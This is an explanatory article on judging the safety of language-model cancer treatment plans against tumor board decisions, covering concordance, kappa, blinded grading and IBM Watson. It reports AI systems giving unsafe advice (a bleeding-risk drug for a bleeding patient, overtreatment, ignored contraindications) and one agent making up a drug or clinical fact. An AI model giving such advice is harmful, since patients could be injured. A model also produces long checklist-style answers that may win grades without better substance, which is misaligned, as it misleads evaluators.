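# Safety of AI-Generated Cancer Treatment Recommendations in Multidisciplinary Care

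## How cancer treatment is decided and what an AI recommendation is

A tumor board, which British hospitals call a multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting, is a regular meeting where specialists agree on how to treat individual patients with cancer. In recent years, researchers have given the same patient files to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asked for treatment plans. The plans usually read well. Most studies either compare the program's plan with a board's plan or ask cancer specialists to grade it, so judging whether a doctor could safely act on the plan requires some knowledge of how specialists decide.

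### From a scan to a treatment plan

Ruth, an invented patient aged 66, sees her doctor because she is coughing up blood. A CT scan shows a 4.5-centimeter mass in her left lung and a swollen lymph node in the middle of her chest. A lung specialist takes small tissue samples (biopsies) from both, and a pathologist finds non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, in each. Further scans show no sign of cancer elsewhere.

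These results determine her *stage*, the summary of how far a cancer has spread. Doctors rate the tumor (T), the nearby lymph nodes (N) and distant spread, or metastasis (M), and combine the three ratings into a stage from I to IV. Ruth has stage IIIA cancer, which means it has reached lymph nodes in her chest but no distant organ. Her *performance status* describes how well she manages daily life. She scores 1 on the usual scale, ECOG, where 0 means fully active and 4 means confined to a bed or chair.

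The laboratory also tests the biopsy for *biomarkers*, features of the tumor that help predict which drugs will work. In lung cancer these include the protein PD-L1, which helps predict whether immunotherapy will work, and changes in genes such as EGFR and ALK, for which targeted drugs exist. Doctors do not always have these results. In *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC*, Cortinovis, Canova and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 101 patients with stage II or III disease at a hospital in Monza, Italy, and found a PD-L1 result for 76 and a gene-sequencing profile for 57.

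Ruth's doctors must also decide the goal of treatment. Treatment with *curative intent* tries to get rid of the cancer for good. Treatment with *palliative intent* tries to lengthen life and relieve symptoms when a cure isn't possible. For Ruth, a cure is still possible, probably through surgery combined with drugs. Drugs or radiation given before surgery are called *neoadjuvant* (or induction) treatment, and those given afterward are called *adjuvant* treatment. The choice of treatment can affect survival. In one large trial that Cortinovis and colleagues cite, 64.6% of patients who received the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab before and after surgery were alive after five years, compared with 53.6% of those who received a placebo.

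Whether surgery is possible depends on both the tumor and the patient. A tumor is *resectable* if a surgeon can remove all of it, and a patient is *operable* if she can withstand the operation. Ruth could have a resectable tumor but lungs too weak for surgery. These assessments can also change during treatment. Of 23 patients in Monza who had drug treatment first, six did not have surgery because the tumor had grown, the tumor had turned out to be unresectable, or the drugs were too toxic.

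If Ruth's cancer later came back in her bones, her doctors would speak of *lines of treatment*. The first drug regimen for the advanced disease is first-line, and whatever follows when it stops working is second-line. A sensible second-line choice depends as much on the treatments the patient has already had as on the latest scan.

Much of this is in *clinical guidelines*, documents in which expert bodies recommend treatments for each stage and biomarker. The main ones come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) in the United States and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). Germany has its own, the S3 guidelines. For many patients, a guideline is enough to decide treatment. For stage III lung cancer, it often leaves several defensible options, and a board is useful for choosing among them.

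### What a board does and what it writes down

Ruth's specialist puts her on the list for the weekly lung board. In Monza, the meeting needs at least one each of the following: medical oncologist (who gives cancer drugs), pulmonologist, thoracic surgeon, radiologist, radiation oncologist and pathologist. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry on *tumor board review* also lists genetics experts, nurses, physical therapists and social workers as possible members.

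The discussion often changes the plan. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations* compared what surgeons proposed for 216 patients at one hospital with what the board then decided. The board added something to the surgeon's plan in 38.4% of cases and replaced the plan in 25.0%. It switched between curative and palliative treatment in only five cases.

Cancer boards often have only a few minutes to discuss each patient. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), a survey of 1,455 UK staff, describes a typical lung board as 11 to 20 people working through 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours. Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017) reports that 624 discussions observed by researchers lasted three minutes on average. Some boards take much longer. In *OpenTumorBoard*,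 Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a median of 17 minutes across 611 cases from meetings posted on YouTube, though boards that publish their meetings are probably not typical.

The written record of a board's discussion is often only a sentence or two. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a complete recorded outcome: the patient "has been recommended neoadjuvant chemoimmunotherapy". Another note in the same collection covers radiation sites, dose, number of sessions, follow-on drugs, pain control and a referral. The length depends on the author and the complexity of the case. Some notes are short partly because they are written in haste, and partly because the treating doctor needs to know the next step and often attended the discussion. Under the Scottish Government's *Effective Cancer Management*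 framework, boards should record the outcome clearly, file it electronically and have a responsible person act on it. This is sensible for running a clinic, but a record of the outcome need not include the options the board rejected or how close the decision was.

### How far boards disagree, and how often nobody follows them

If Ruth lived in another city, she might get a different plan. *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues, 2020) compared how 11 Dutch lung tumor boards assessed ten patients from identical reports and images. Agreement on the broad type of treatment was 57.3%, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.43. For two of the ten patients, the boards disagreed about whether the cancer had spread to distant organs. The researchers chose these patients because they were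 difficult, so the results are weak evidence about routine cases.

Agreement between boards is even lower for sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue and bone. *The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025) put five cases to 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria. In the median case, only a third of the boards gave the most popular recommendation. That rose to 47.6% when treatments were counted as the same if they differed only in whether they came before or after surgery, or in the use of heat therapy. Yet the boards rated their own internal consensus at an average of 9.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. Strong agreement within one board therefore appears to be weak evidence that another board would make the same recommendation.

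The Royal College of Radiologists' *Proposals for the reshaping of cancer services in England* (2025) notes that a board can only recommend treatment, and that the decision itself needs the patient present. *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice* (Vinod, Wellege and colleagues, 2021) followed 771 patients after board meetings at an Australian hospital. Doctors carried out the recommendation fully for 79.4%, partly for 12.8% and not at all for 7.8%. Among lung patients, 15.5% received none of what the board had advised, the highest share of any group. The most common known reason for not following the recommendation, across all the boards, was that the patient or a guardian decided otherwise. An audit of 3,815 cases in Bonn, *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions*, found that doctors followed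 80.1% of recommendations. Most departures were due to the patient's wishes, death, or other illnesses or side effects.

### How a language model produces a recommendation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. To get a treatment plan, someone gives the model the text of the case and a *prompt*, the written instructions for what to do with that text.

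In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) used the files that a hospital in Split, Croatia, had prepared for 100 lung board discussions. They removed the patients' identities and the board's conclusions but left the rest unchanged, including gaps and findings out of chronological order. They ran each case once through two models, GPT-5-Thinking from OpenAI and the Chinese model Deepseek-v3-r1. They prompted each model to act as a board-certified oncologist, cite the NCCN and ESMO guidelines, and recommend further scans, further pathology tests and treatment under set headings. The models received the radiologist's and pathologist's written reports but no images.

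A case plus the prompt averaged about 1,800 tokens, and GPT-5-Thinking returned about 1,400, at a cost of under one US cent. For Ruth, that would mean a page or two with a summary, a list of tests and a reasoned plan, compared with the one line from her board.

A *plain model* works from the case and what it learned in training. Telling it to follow a guideline does not give it the guideline's text. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own study, in which two small models running on a hospital laptop were told to prioritize the German S3 guideline but were not given its text, so any citation came from what the models had learned in training.

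In *retrieval*, software searches a library of guidelines or other documents for passages relevant to the case and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In an *agent*, the model can also choose and run tools, such as a web search or an image analyzer, and use the results in its next step. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4 a set of such tools and a library of about 6,800 medical documents. On 20 simulated patients, GPT-4 alone produced 30.3% of the points that experts expected in a good answer, and GPT-4 with the tools and documents produced 87.2%. GPT-4 is now an old model. The study also added the tools and documents together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from retrieval.

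A *multi-agent system* has several agents that divide the work and exchange results, for instance one for pathology and another for surgery. Asking one model to play several roles is different, though the two are easily confused. For example, *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* used a single prompt to have the model speak in turn as surgeon, oncologist, radiologist and pathologist and then write a consensus.

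Asking a model to role-play specialists may add less than it seems to. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) ran 100 cases of digestive-tract cancer through GPT-5 as a simulated board, as a panel of deliberating experts and as three separate specialists, and also took a majority vote of the specialists. Each version matched the real board in 78 to 87 cases, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. The three simulated specialists used the right vocabulary for their fields but gave the same recommendation in 72 cases, so three answers from one model are not three independent opinions. The experiment did not test whether agents built on different models and different documents would disagree more usefully.

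### What counts as an error, and as safe

A *critical error* is a recommendation or omission that could plausibly cause death, severe injury or the loss of a chance of cure. Buhr and colleagues' figures include a likely example, in which the board planned curative treatment for one of the 17 patients and one of the models proposed palliative treatment. If the board was right, following the model would have taken away that patient's chance of a cure.

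An *error of omission* does harm through what the recommendation leaves out. In the same study, some model-generated answers omitted adjuvant treatment for patients whose risk factors called for it. Boards also make omissions. In one case, a board amended its plan after a model's answer drew attention to a CT finding that nobody had followed up.

An *error of commission* is a recommendation to do something harmful. A human team nearly made one in a meeting that Li and colleagues transcribed. Someone proposed radiation to the area where a patient's prostate had been, then withdrew the idea when the radiation oncologist noticed that the area had already received 71.8 gray, a full course. Buhr and colleagues found that their models, too, sometimes failed to account for earlier radiotherapy that was clearly recorded in the file.

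Studies differ in which recommendations they count as unsafe. Buhr and colleagues asked board members to flag "hazardous" advice, meaning any advice that could directly or indirectly harm the patient, including advice that contradicted guidelines. This category includes far more than critical errors, so a count of hazardous recommendations can't be used as a count of critical errors, or the reverse.

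Here, *safety* means how serious a model's errors are, and *reliability* means whether its performance holds up across repeated runs, different patients and different hospitals. A model that recommended the same dangerous dose every time would be consistent but unsafe. A model can also perform well on average in one setting and worse in another. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did much worse at an outside hospital than its developers' data had suggested.

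People who debate whether AI treatment recommendations are safe cite five kinds of evidence. The first is concordance, the share of cases in which the model's plan matches the board's. The second is blinded grading, in which specialists grade plans without knowing whether a model or a board wrote them. The third is safety-gated scoring, which fails a plan or caps its score for a single critical error, however good the rest of the plan is. The fourth is whether patients whose treatment matched the model's advice lived longer or came to less harm. The fifth is supervision, the argument that a clinician will read each recommendation and stop the bad ones.

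## Agreement with the tumor board as evidence of safety

The simplest way to check an AI treatment plan is to compare it with the tumor board's decision. Researchers and companies have often treated high agreement as a sign that a program is fit to use. This is reasonable because hospitals already treat the board's decision as the standard of care for difficult cancers. A plan that doctors would follow if the board proposed it shouldn't be more dangerous because a program wrote it.

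Concordance is also easy to measure. Tumor boards record a decision for each patient they review, so researchers can run a program on old files and count the matches without waiting years for survival data or exposing anyone to the program's advice. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) uses board decisions as its reference because they involve more deliberation than any other decisions the study's hospital routinely documents.

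Tumor boards are also scarce. In *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation republished by Scientific American, S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India says that for every case his board discusses, there are five it can't. If a program reliably reproduced the board's decisions, those five patients would get something close to a board's advice.

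### IBM's Watson for Oncology

Somashekhar was talking about Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s, before today's language models. Watson showed the preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it on the treatments they preferred for each kind of patient, not on how long patients had lived.

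The best-known concordance study came from Manipal, where Watson and the board assessed the same 638 breast cancers. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role*, 90% of Watson's recommendations matched the board's. The figure was nearly 80% for patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs and 45% for the rest. The three figures can't all use the same definition of a match, because no mix of 80% and 45% averages 90%. The overall figure presumably used a looser definition, such as one that counted Watson's orange options as well as its green ones. In Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options 90% of the time*, Andrew Norden, then a deputy chief health officer at IBM, said that the study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right, but he still thought the 90% figure validated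 Watson as useful.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 Watson studies with concordance from 23.2% to 95.83%. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The doctors complained that Watson put too much weight on American research. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment that Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Low concordance in these places partly reflected differences between local practice and practice in New York.

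High concordance can have the same cause. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts chose treatments for 88 cases. The one who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering picked Watson's green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson mainly reproduced that hospital's habits. Concordance can also be circular. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, so comparing Watson with the treatments given there would show almost perfect agreement whether the advice was good or bad.

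In July 2018, STAT reported on slides that an IBM executive had presented the previous summer. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. According to the slides, the errors came largely from Watson's training, which had relied on a small number of invented cases and the views of a few specialists. In one example from Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), Watson recommended treating a severely bleeding patient with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) states that no patients were harmed.

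These reports are consistent with the concordance studies, because a program can match the board for nine patients out of ten and recommend a deadly drug for the tenth. In a concordance study, that recommendation counts as one disagreement, the same as if Watson and the board had chosen different but equally good drugs.

### Correcting for chance

Two sources can agree often just because one answer is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

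$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the concordance written as a fraction, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the board and the model each chose treatments at their usual rates but without regard to the patient. This chance agreement is the sum, across treatment categories, of the share of cases in which the board chose the category multiplied by the share in which the model chose it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

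Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal in the study by Jo and colleagues of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts at a South Korean hospital. The board chose chemotherapy for 77 patients, surgery for 25, active surveillance for two, further evaluation for two and radiation for one. Always choosing chemotherapy would match the board in 77 of 107 cases (72.0%), but the kappa would be 0 because $p_o$ and $p_e$ would both be 0.72.

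A fair comparison of this rule with the models requires sorting the models' plans and the board's into the same categories. Jo and colleagues used the same five categories for every plan and classified a plan with several stages by its first treatment. The results for each model's first answer were as follows.

| Source of the answer | Matches with the board, of 107 | Concordance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
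| GPT-4o | 78 | 72.9% | 0.434 |
| Always "chemotherapy" | 77 | 72.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 68.2% | 0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 | 67.3% | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 48.6% | 0.115 |

Three of the four models matched the board less often than a rule that gives every patient the same recommendation, and GPT-4o matched it in one more case than the rule did. When Jo and colleagues averaged four runs of each model, concordance ranged from 59.3% to 72.4%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but 70% concordance would be just as hard to interpret for them if most of the board's decisions were the same.

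The kappas show that the models could distinguish between patients to some extent. GPT-4o's kappa implies that its mix of answers would have matched the board's about 52% of the time by chance ($p_e \approx 0.52$), well below its actual 72.9%. But all four models were worse at identifying patients for surgery than for chemotherapy. Jo and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.400 to 0.520 for surgery and 0.621 to 0.836 for chemotherapy. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and for surgery it falls both when a model misses the board's surgical patients and when it proposes surgery for others. The low surgery scores are worrying for safety, since surgery is usually the best chance of a cure for these cancers. The "chemotherapy" rule would delay or deny surgery for all 25 patients the board wanted to operate on and still have the second-highest concordance in the table.

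Kappa can also change which of two results looks better. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with a German board on 50 patients with bile duct cancer and 50 with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. For hepatocellular carcinoma, ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) matched the board in 66% of cases, lower than GPT-4o's 72.9% in the Korean study, but its kappa was higher, at 0.604. The German board's decisions were spread over nine categories, so chance would have produced agreement in only about 14% of cases.

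On the scale that Palzer and colleagues use, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels don't correspond to any rate of harm. Ordinary kappa, like concordance, gives every disagreement the same weight. For the bile duct cancers, kappa was 0.688 for ChatGPT and 0.425 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, in 19 of the 22 cases where Claude differed from the board, it recommended more tests before choosing a treatment. Unnecessary tests can cause harmful delays, but 38% of these patients had no tissue sample confirming cancer, so some of the recommendations may have been sensible. Claude's lower kappa is therefore not good evidence that its advice was more dangerous.

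### How the definition of a match changes the result

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, report one of the highest agreement rates for a recent model. They gave ChatGPT-5.2 the details of 125 patients with pancreatic cancer whom a Chinese hospital's tumor board had discussed before any treatment. The comparison used five broad categories of initial treatment, and the model's plan fell into the same category as the board's in 119 cases (95.2%). The comparison did not cover the choice of drugs, their doses or the order of treatments.

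The stage of a pancreatic cancer often determines the broad type of treatment. ChatGPT agreed with the board for all 22 patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs and all 38 with borderline resectable tumors. It agreed least often for patients with clearly resectable tumors, in 32 of 36 cases. Liu and colleagues did not test a simple decision tree on the same patients, and they acknowledge that one might have done as well.

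The choice of patients also affects concordance. The board had discussed 269 patients, but the researchers used only the 125 with complete information and kept no record of why they had excluded the other 144. If ChatGPT had failed on all 144, its concordance would have been 44%. That result is unlikely, but incomplete cases are probably harder than complete ones. In the Korean study, which also used five categories, GPT-5.2 reached only 68.2%. Its 107 patients were consecutive cases, and 30 of them had recurrent cancer or were already in treatment. The number of categories therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two studies.

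OpenTumorBoard, a collection of recorded board meetings from Li and colleagues, sets a much stricter test. Each of 14 models received the case summary and slides for 184 patients, simulated each meeting, and wrote a short conclusion. Another language model then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 against the real board's decisions. A score of 5 means the conclusion preserves every decision and condition, and 3 means it preserves the overall plan but gets a substantial part of it wrong. A score of 2 means it would meaningfully change the course of the patient's treatment, and 1 means it reverses the board's main decision or recommends nothing identifiable. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 2.78.

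Li and colleagues have not yet checked these scores against clinicians' judgment, and an average doesn't show how many conclusions scored 1. In a separate test, nine models answered individual questions from the meetings. The scoring model, which recorded critical errors separately from agreement, found them in 5.6% to 43.5% of answers, depending on which model answered. Critical errors included any answer that introduced a contradiction, so not all of them would have endangered a patient.

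The studies that reported 95.2% and 2.78 out of 5 used different models and different patients, so scoring the same answers under two definitions of agreement is more informative. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of older programs, includes a lung cancer assistant that could use either guideline rules or probabilities. It matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases with guideline rules and 27% with probabilities. Counting partial matches raised these figures to 79% and 76%, which nearly eliminated the difference between the two methods.

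In the German liver study, Palzer and colleagues classified drug treatment meant to make surgery possible separately from palliative drug treatment. For three patients with bile duct cancer, the board chose drugs with a view to surgery and ChatGPT chose palliative drugs. For another patient, the choices were reversed. Under the Korean study's rules, all four would have counted as matches because both plans start with drugs. ChatGPT's concordance would have risen from 80% to 88%, even though the plans differed on whether to try for a cure, which is among the most important decisions a board makes.

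Zoller and colleagues used a more detailed definition of a match to test HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers that draws on guideline flowcharts and more than 2,000 past board cases from Heidelberg. Two blood cancer specialists gave each plan up to four points for the choice of drugs, two for the aim of treatment and four for adapting doses and risks to the patient. Eight or more points counted as a match. HemaGuide matched the board in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%) from a hospital in Munich. The researchers also ran it in Heidelberg for a month, on the day before each board met and without showing the doctors its answers, and it matched the board in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%).

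The Munich result is more convincing than the Heidelberg one because HemaGuide's stored past cases came from Heidelberg, so agreement there could partly reflect imitation of that hospital's habits. The detailed definition of a match also makes a high score harder to get. In a smaller experiment with 15 difficult cases, the full agent reached eight points in 13, while a plain language model without its tools reached eight in none. But a plan with the right drugs and aim needs only two of the four points for doses and risks to reach the threshold, so it could contain a dangerous dose and still count as a match.

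Because studies define agreement in so many ways, the overall range of results is not very informative. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies that compared language models with boards, covering 3,513 patients. Concordance ranged from 16% to 100%, and a third of the studies had a high risk of bias. The review also reports that models recommended too much treatment for frail patients and occasionally made life-threatening recommendations.

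### Shared mistakes and acceptable alternatives

Even with a better definition of a match, concordance would be an imperfect measure of safety, because the board can be wrong. Suppose a board makes a serious mistake for five out of 100 patients. A program that copies all 100 decisions has a concordance of 100%, while a safer program that copies the 95 good decisions and corrects the five bad ones has a concordance of 95%.

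Boards and models can easily make the same mistake. If the case file gives the wrong stage, both may choose the treatment for that stage, which would be wrong for the patient. But in the head and neck cancer study by Buhr and colleagues, a model's answer prompted a board to follow up a neglected CT finding. A strict comparison with the board's original plan would count that answer against the model.

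Palzer and colleagues examined the outcomes of four patients with bile duct cancer for whom the board recommended surgery and ChatGPT did not. Surgeons completely removed the tumor in two of them, and both were alive at the last follow-up. Surgeons found the other two inoperable after surgery had begun. One of them had serious complications, and both have since died. The board's plan appears to have given the first two patients a chance of cure that they probably would not have had under ChatGPT's plan, but ChatGPT's plan would have spared the other two an operation that didn't help. Four patients are far too few to show which source was better, but they show that a disagreement can't automatically be counted as the model's error. Palzer and colleagues also cite an earlier study of liver cancer in which agreement between models and doctors was not necessarily associated with better outcomes.

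When a program and a tumor board disagree, both plans are often acceptable. Dutch lung boards agreed with one another only 57.3% of the time on difficult cases, so even an excellent program could not match all of them. Zoller and colleagues sorted HemaGuide's disagreements by type and found that about half were alternative drug regimens consistent with guidelines. The remaining plans, for roughly 40 patients in Munich, differed from the board's in other ways. In two of the 664 cases in the whole evaluation, HemaGuide made up a drug, a clinical fact or part of the patient's treatment history.

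ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in Hyderabad, India, in which a board and ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-5) assessed the same 106 patients in parallel. They agreed fully on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Among the 35 cases of partial agreement, ChatGPT's plan was judged better in 21 and the board's in 14. This split could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the assumption that the board is right whenever the two differ.

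In the Hyderabad results, agreement also varied with the type of decision. It was highest on whether to aim for a cure, where ChatGPT and the board agreed fully in 84.6% of cases, and lower on the choice of drugs and on further tests. The 84.6% is not reassuring without a review of the remaining cases, because a wrong decision about whether to aim for a cure may be the most harmful kind.

### Sending disagreements to independent experts

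Defenders of concordance can answer much of this criticism by sending disputed cases to independent experts, who decide whether the model's plan was better, acceptable, worse or dangerous, instead of counting every disagreement as an error. The experts would review only the disputed cases, which in the Munich study would have meant 101 cases instead of 555. Zoller and colleagues recommend this kind of independent review for future studies. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in Thailand, in which a panel of experts compared Watson's options with the treatments that patients had received, though several of the paper's authors worked for IBM.

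Independent expert review would address most of the objections about disagreements. The experts would distinguish a harmless difference in drugs from a fatal one, and they would credit a model for correcting the board. Their review would be less useful if they came from the same board, since they would probably share its habits.

The remaining weakness is that nobody reviews the cases where the model and the board agree. In Munich, there were 454 such cases. If the board and HemaGuide had made the same dangerous mistake in 1% of them, it would have affected four or five patients, and the experts would not have seen their files. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding a random sample of the agreed cases to the disputed ones and not telling the experts which plan came from the board.

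## Blinded expert ratings as evidence of safety

Graders who don't know who wrote each plan can rate the AI's plan higher when it improves on the board's, whereas a concordance score, which counts matches with the board's plan, would penalize the difference. Graders can also judge details that concordance scores often leave out, such as doses, the order of treatments and missing tests.

Hiding the source matters because people judge advice partly by where it comes from. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a bias against medical advice labeled as AI-generated. Doctors might also favor their colleagues' advice or be too impressed by a new program.

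Blinded grading also tests the human plan instead of assuming that it is right. Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, asked two reviewers to grade five treatment plans for each of 27 Romanian patients, four from models and one that the patient had actually received. The reviewers agreed that a plan was potentially unsafe only once, and that plan was a treatment a patient had received. A concordance study would have used that treatment as the correct answer, though one case doesn't show that doctors are less safe than models.

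### The Split lung cancer study

One of the strongest results for a model comes from Split, where Viculin and colleagues ran 100 lung board cases through GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek. The cases were consecutive, so nobody could select easier ones. The board discussed the first 50 before its members knew about the comparison and the other 50 afterward. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals, in Mostar and Osijek, graded the board's decisions and the models' plans from 1 to 5 with the labels removed. When their scores differed, they discussed them and agreed on a final grade.

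GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 in the first phase, compared with 4.14 for the board, and 4.79 in the second, compared with 4.34. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. DeepSeek also scored higher than the board in both the first phase (4.56 to 4.14) and the second (4.54 to 4.34), but its lead in the second could be due to chance.

However, the graders scored the models and the board differently. They gave each model separate scores for further scans, further pathology tests, treatment and overall usefulness, and the headline figure is the average of the first three. They gave the board a single overall grade.

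| Score, from 1 to 5 | First 50 cases | Second 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking: further scans | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| GPT-5-Thinking: further pathology tests | 4.88 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5-Thinking: treatment | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5-Thinking: reported average of these three | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking: overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| Board: overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |

Usefulness is the fairest score to compare with the board's grade, because both describe the plan as a whole. GPT-5-Thinking's usefulness score was 0.68 above the board's grade in the first phase but only 0.16 above it in the second, about a third of the headline difference of 0.45. The model's second-phase score for treatment alone was only 0.12 above the board's overall grade. The second-phase 95% confidence intervals for usefulness (4.24 to 4.76) and the board's grade (4.16 to 4.52) overlap heavily. The first phase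 clearly favors the model, but the second is weak evidence that its plans were better overall.

A more serious problem is that the two graders barely agreed. Viculin and colleagues measured their agreement before the discussion with weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes a three-point difference more than a one-point difference. Weighted kappa for GPT-5-Thinking's four scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.19, which is close to chance.

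Viculin and colleagues attribute these low values to a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when nearly every score is at the top of the scale. Two graders who give almost everything a 5 will often agree by chance, so even a few disagreements produce a low kappa. This explanation is partly right, because the graders were within one point of each other on at least 91% of the model's plans. But if two experts give most plans a 5 and don't agree on which plans deserve less, their scores can't reliably identify the bad ones. The ceiling effect also explains less about the board's grades, which were more spread out but still had a kappa of only 0.17. The graders differed by more than one point in about 31% of those cases.

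One grader was apparently much stricter with the board than the other, giving it an average of 3.30 against 4.26, but there is probably a misprint in these figures. The 3.30 is near the bottom of its reported confidence interval, 3.23 to 4.15, when an average is normally near the middle. An interval that wide is also impossible for about 100 grades on a five-point scale. The board's final grades average 4.24 over the two phases, nearly the same as the lenient grader's 4.26, whereas splitting the difference would have given 3.78. Either the strict grader gave way almost every time or the 3.30 is wrong. If the 3.30 is right, the gap of 0.96 between the graders is larger than GPT-5-Thinking's lead over the board in either phase.

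### Plans that scored badly

A high average safety score can hide a few unsafe plans. Clinicians scored cancer treatment plans written by the AI program OncoBrain from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less concern about safety. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026) reports an average of 4.80 from 50 reviews by subspecialist oncologists. That average could come from forty 5s and ten 4s, or from forty-seven 5s, one 3 and two 1s. The second set would be much more alarming because two reviews would have given the lowest possible score.

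Viculin and colleagues therefore did something more useful for safety than comparing averages. They reviewed every case in which a model had scored 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness. GPT-5-Thinking had three such cases out of 100, all in the second phase, and DeepSeek had 16. The review found four patterns of error, which were much more common in DeepSeek's plans:

- When the stage was uncertain, the models tended to recommend aggressive treatment without first recommending tests to confirm the stage. For instance, they might propose chemotherapy with radiation when a scan had only raised the suspicion of cancer in a lymph node and nobody had taken a sample. Some patients with early cancer could have received far too much treatment.
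- The models overlooked reasons for caution in the patient's history. One plan recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with a bulge in the aorta and a clot in another large vessel, without discussing the risk. Another recommended pembrolizumab before and after surgery without addressing the patient's blood thinners.
- Some plans included immunotherapy without giving enough weight to a low PD-L1 result, or did not discuss starting with chemotherapy instead.
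- In one case, the patient had a fast-growing neuroendocrine tumor (a cancer of hormone-producing cells), and the model recommended drugs better suited to slow-growing ones.

A board would want to know about these errors, and the average scores don't reveal them. But 3% is not GPT-5-Thinking's rate of dangerous errors, because some low-scoring plans may have been poor but harmless, and the review would have missed any dangerous detail in a plan that scored 3 or more. Viculin and colleagues also don't describe a similar review of the board's lowest-graded decisions, so the study can't show whether the board made such errors more or less often than GPT-5-Thinking.

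### Long checklists and short notes

The graders in Split did not know the source of each plan, but they could see its style. GPT-5-Thinking's plans were much longer than a typical board note. Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce a "full checklist" response that may score well on this kind of scale. A board's note often leaves out the options the board rejected, so it can look incomplete even if the board's reasoning was complete.

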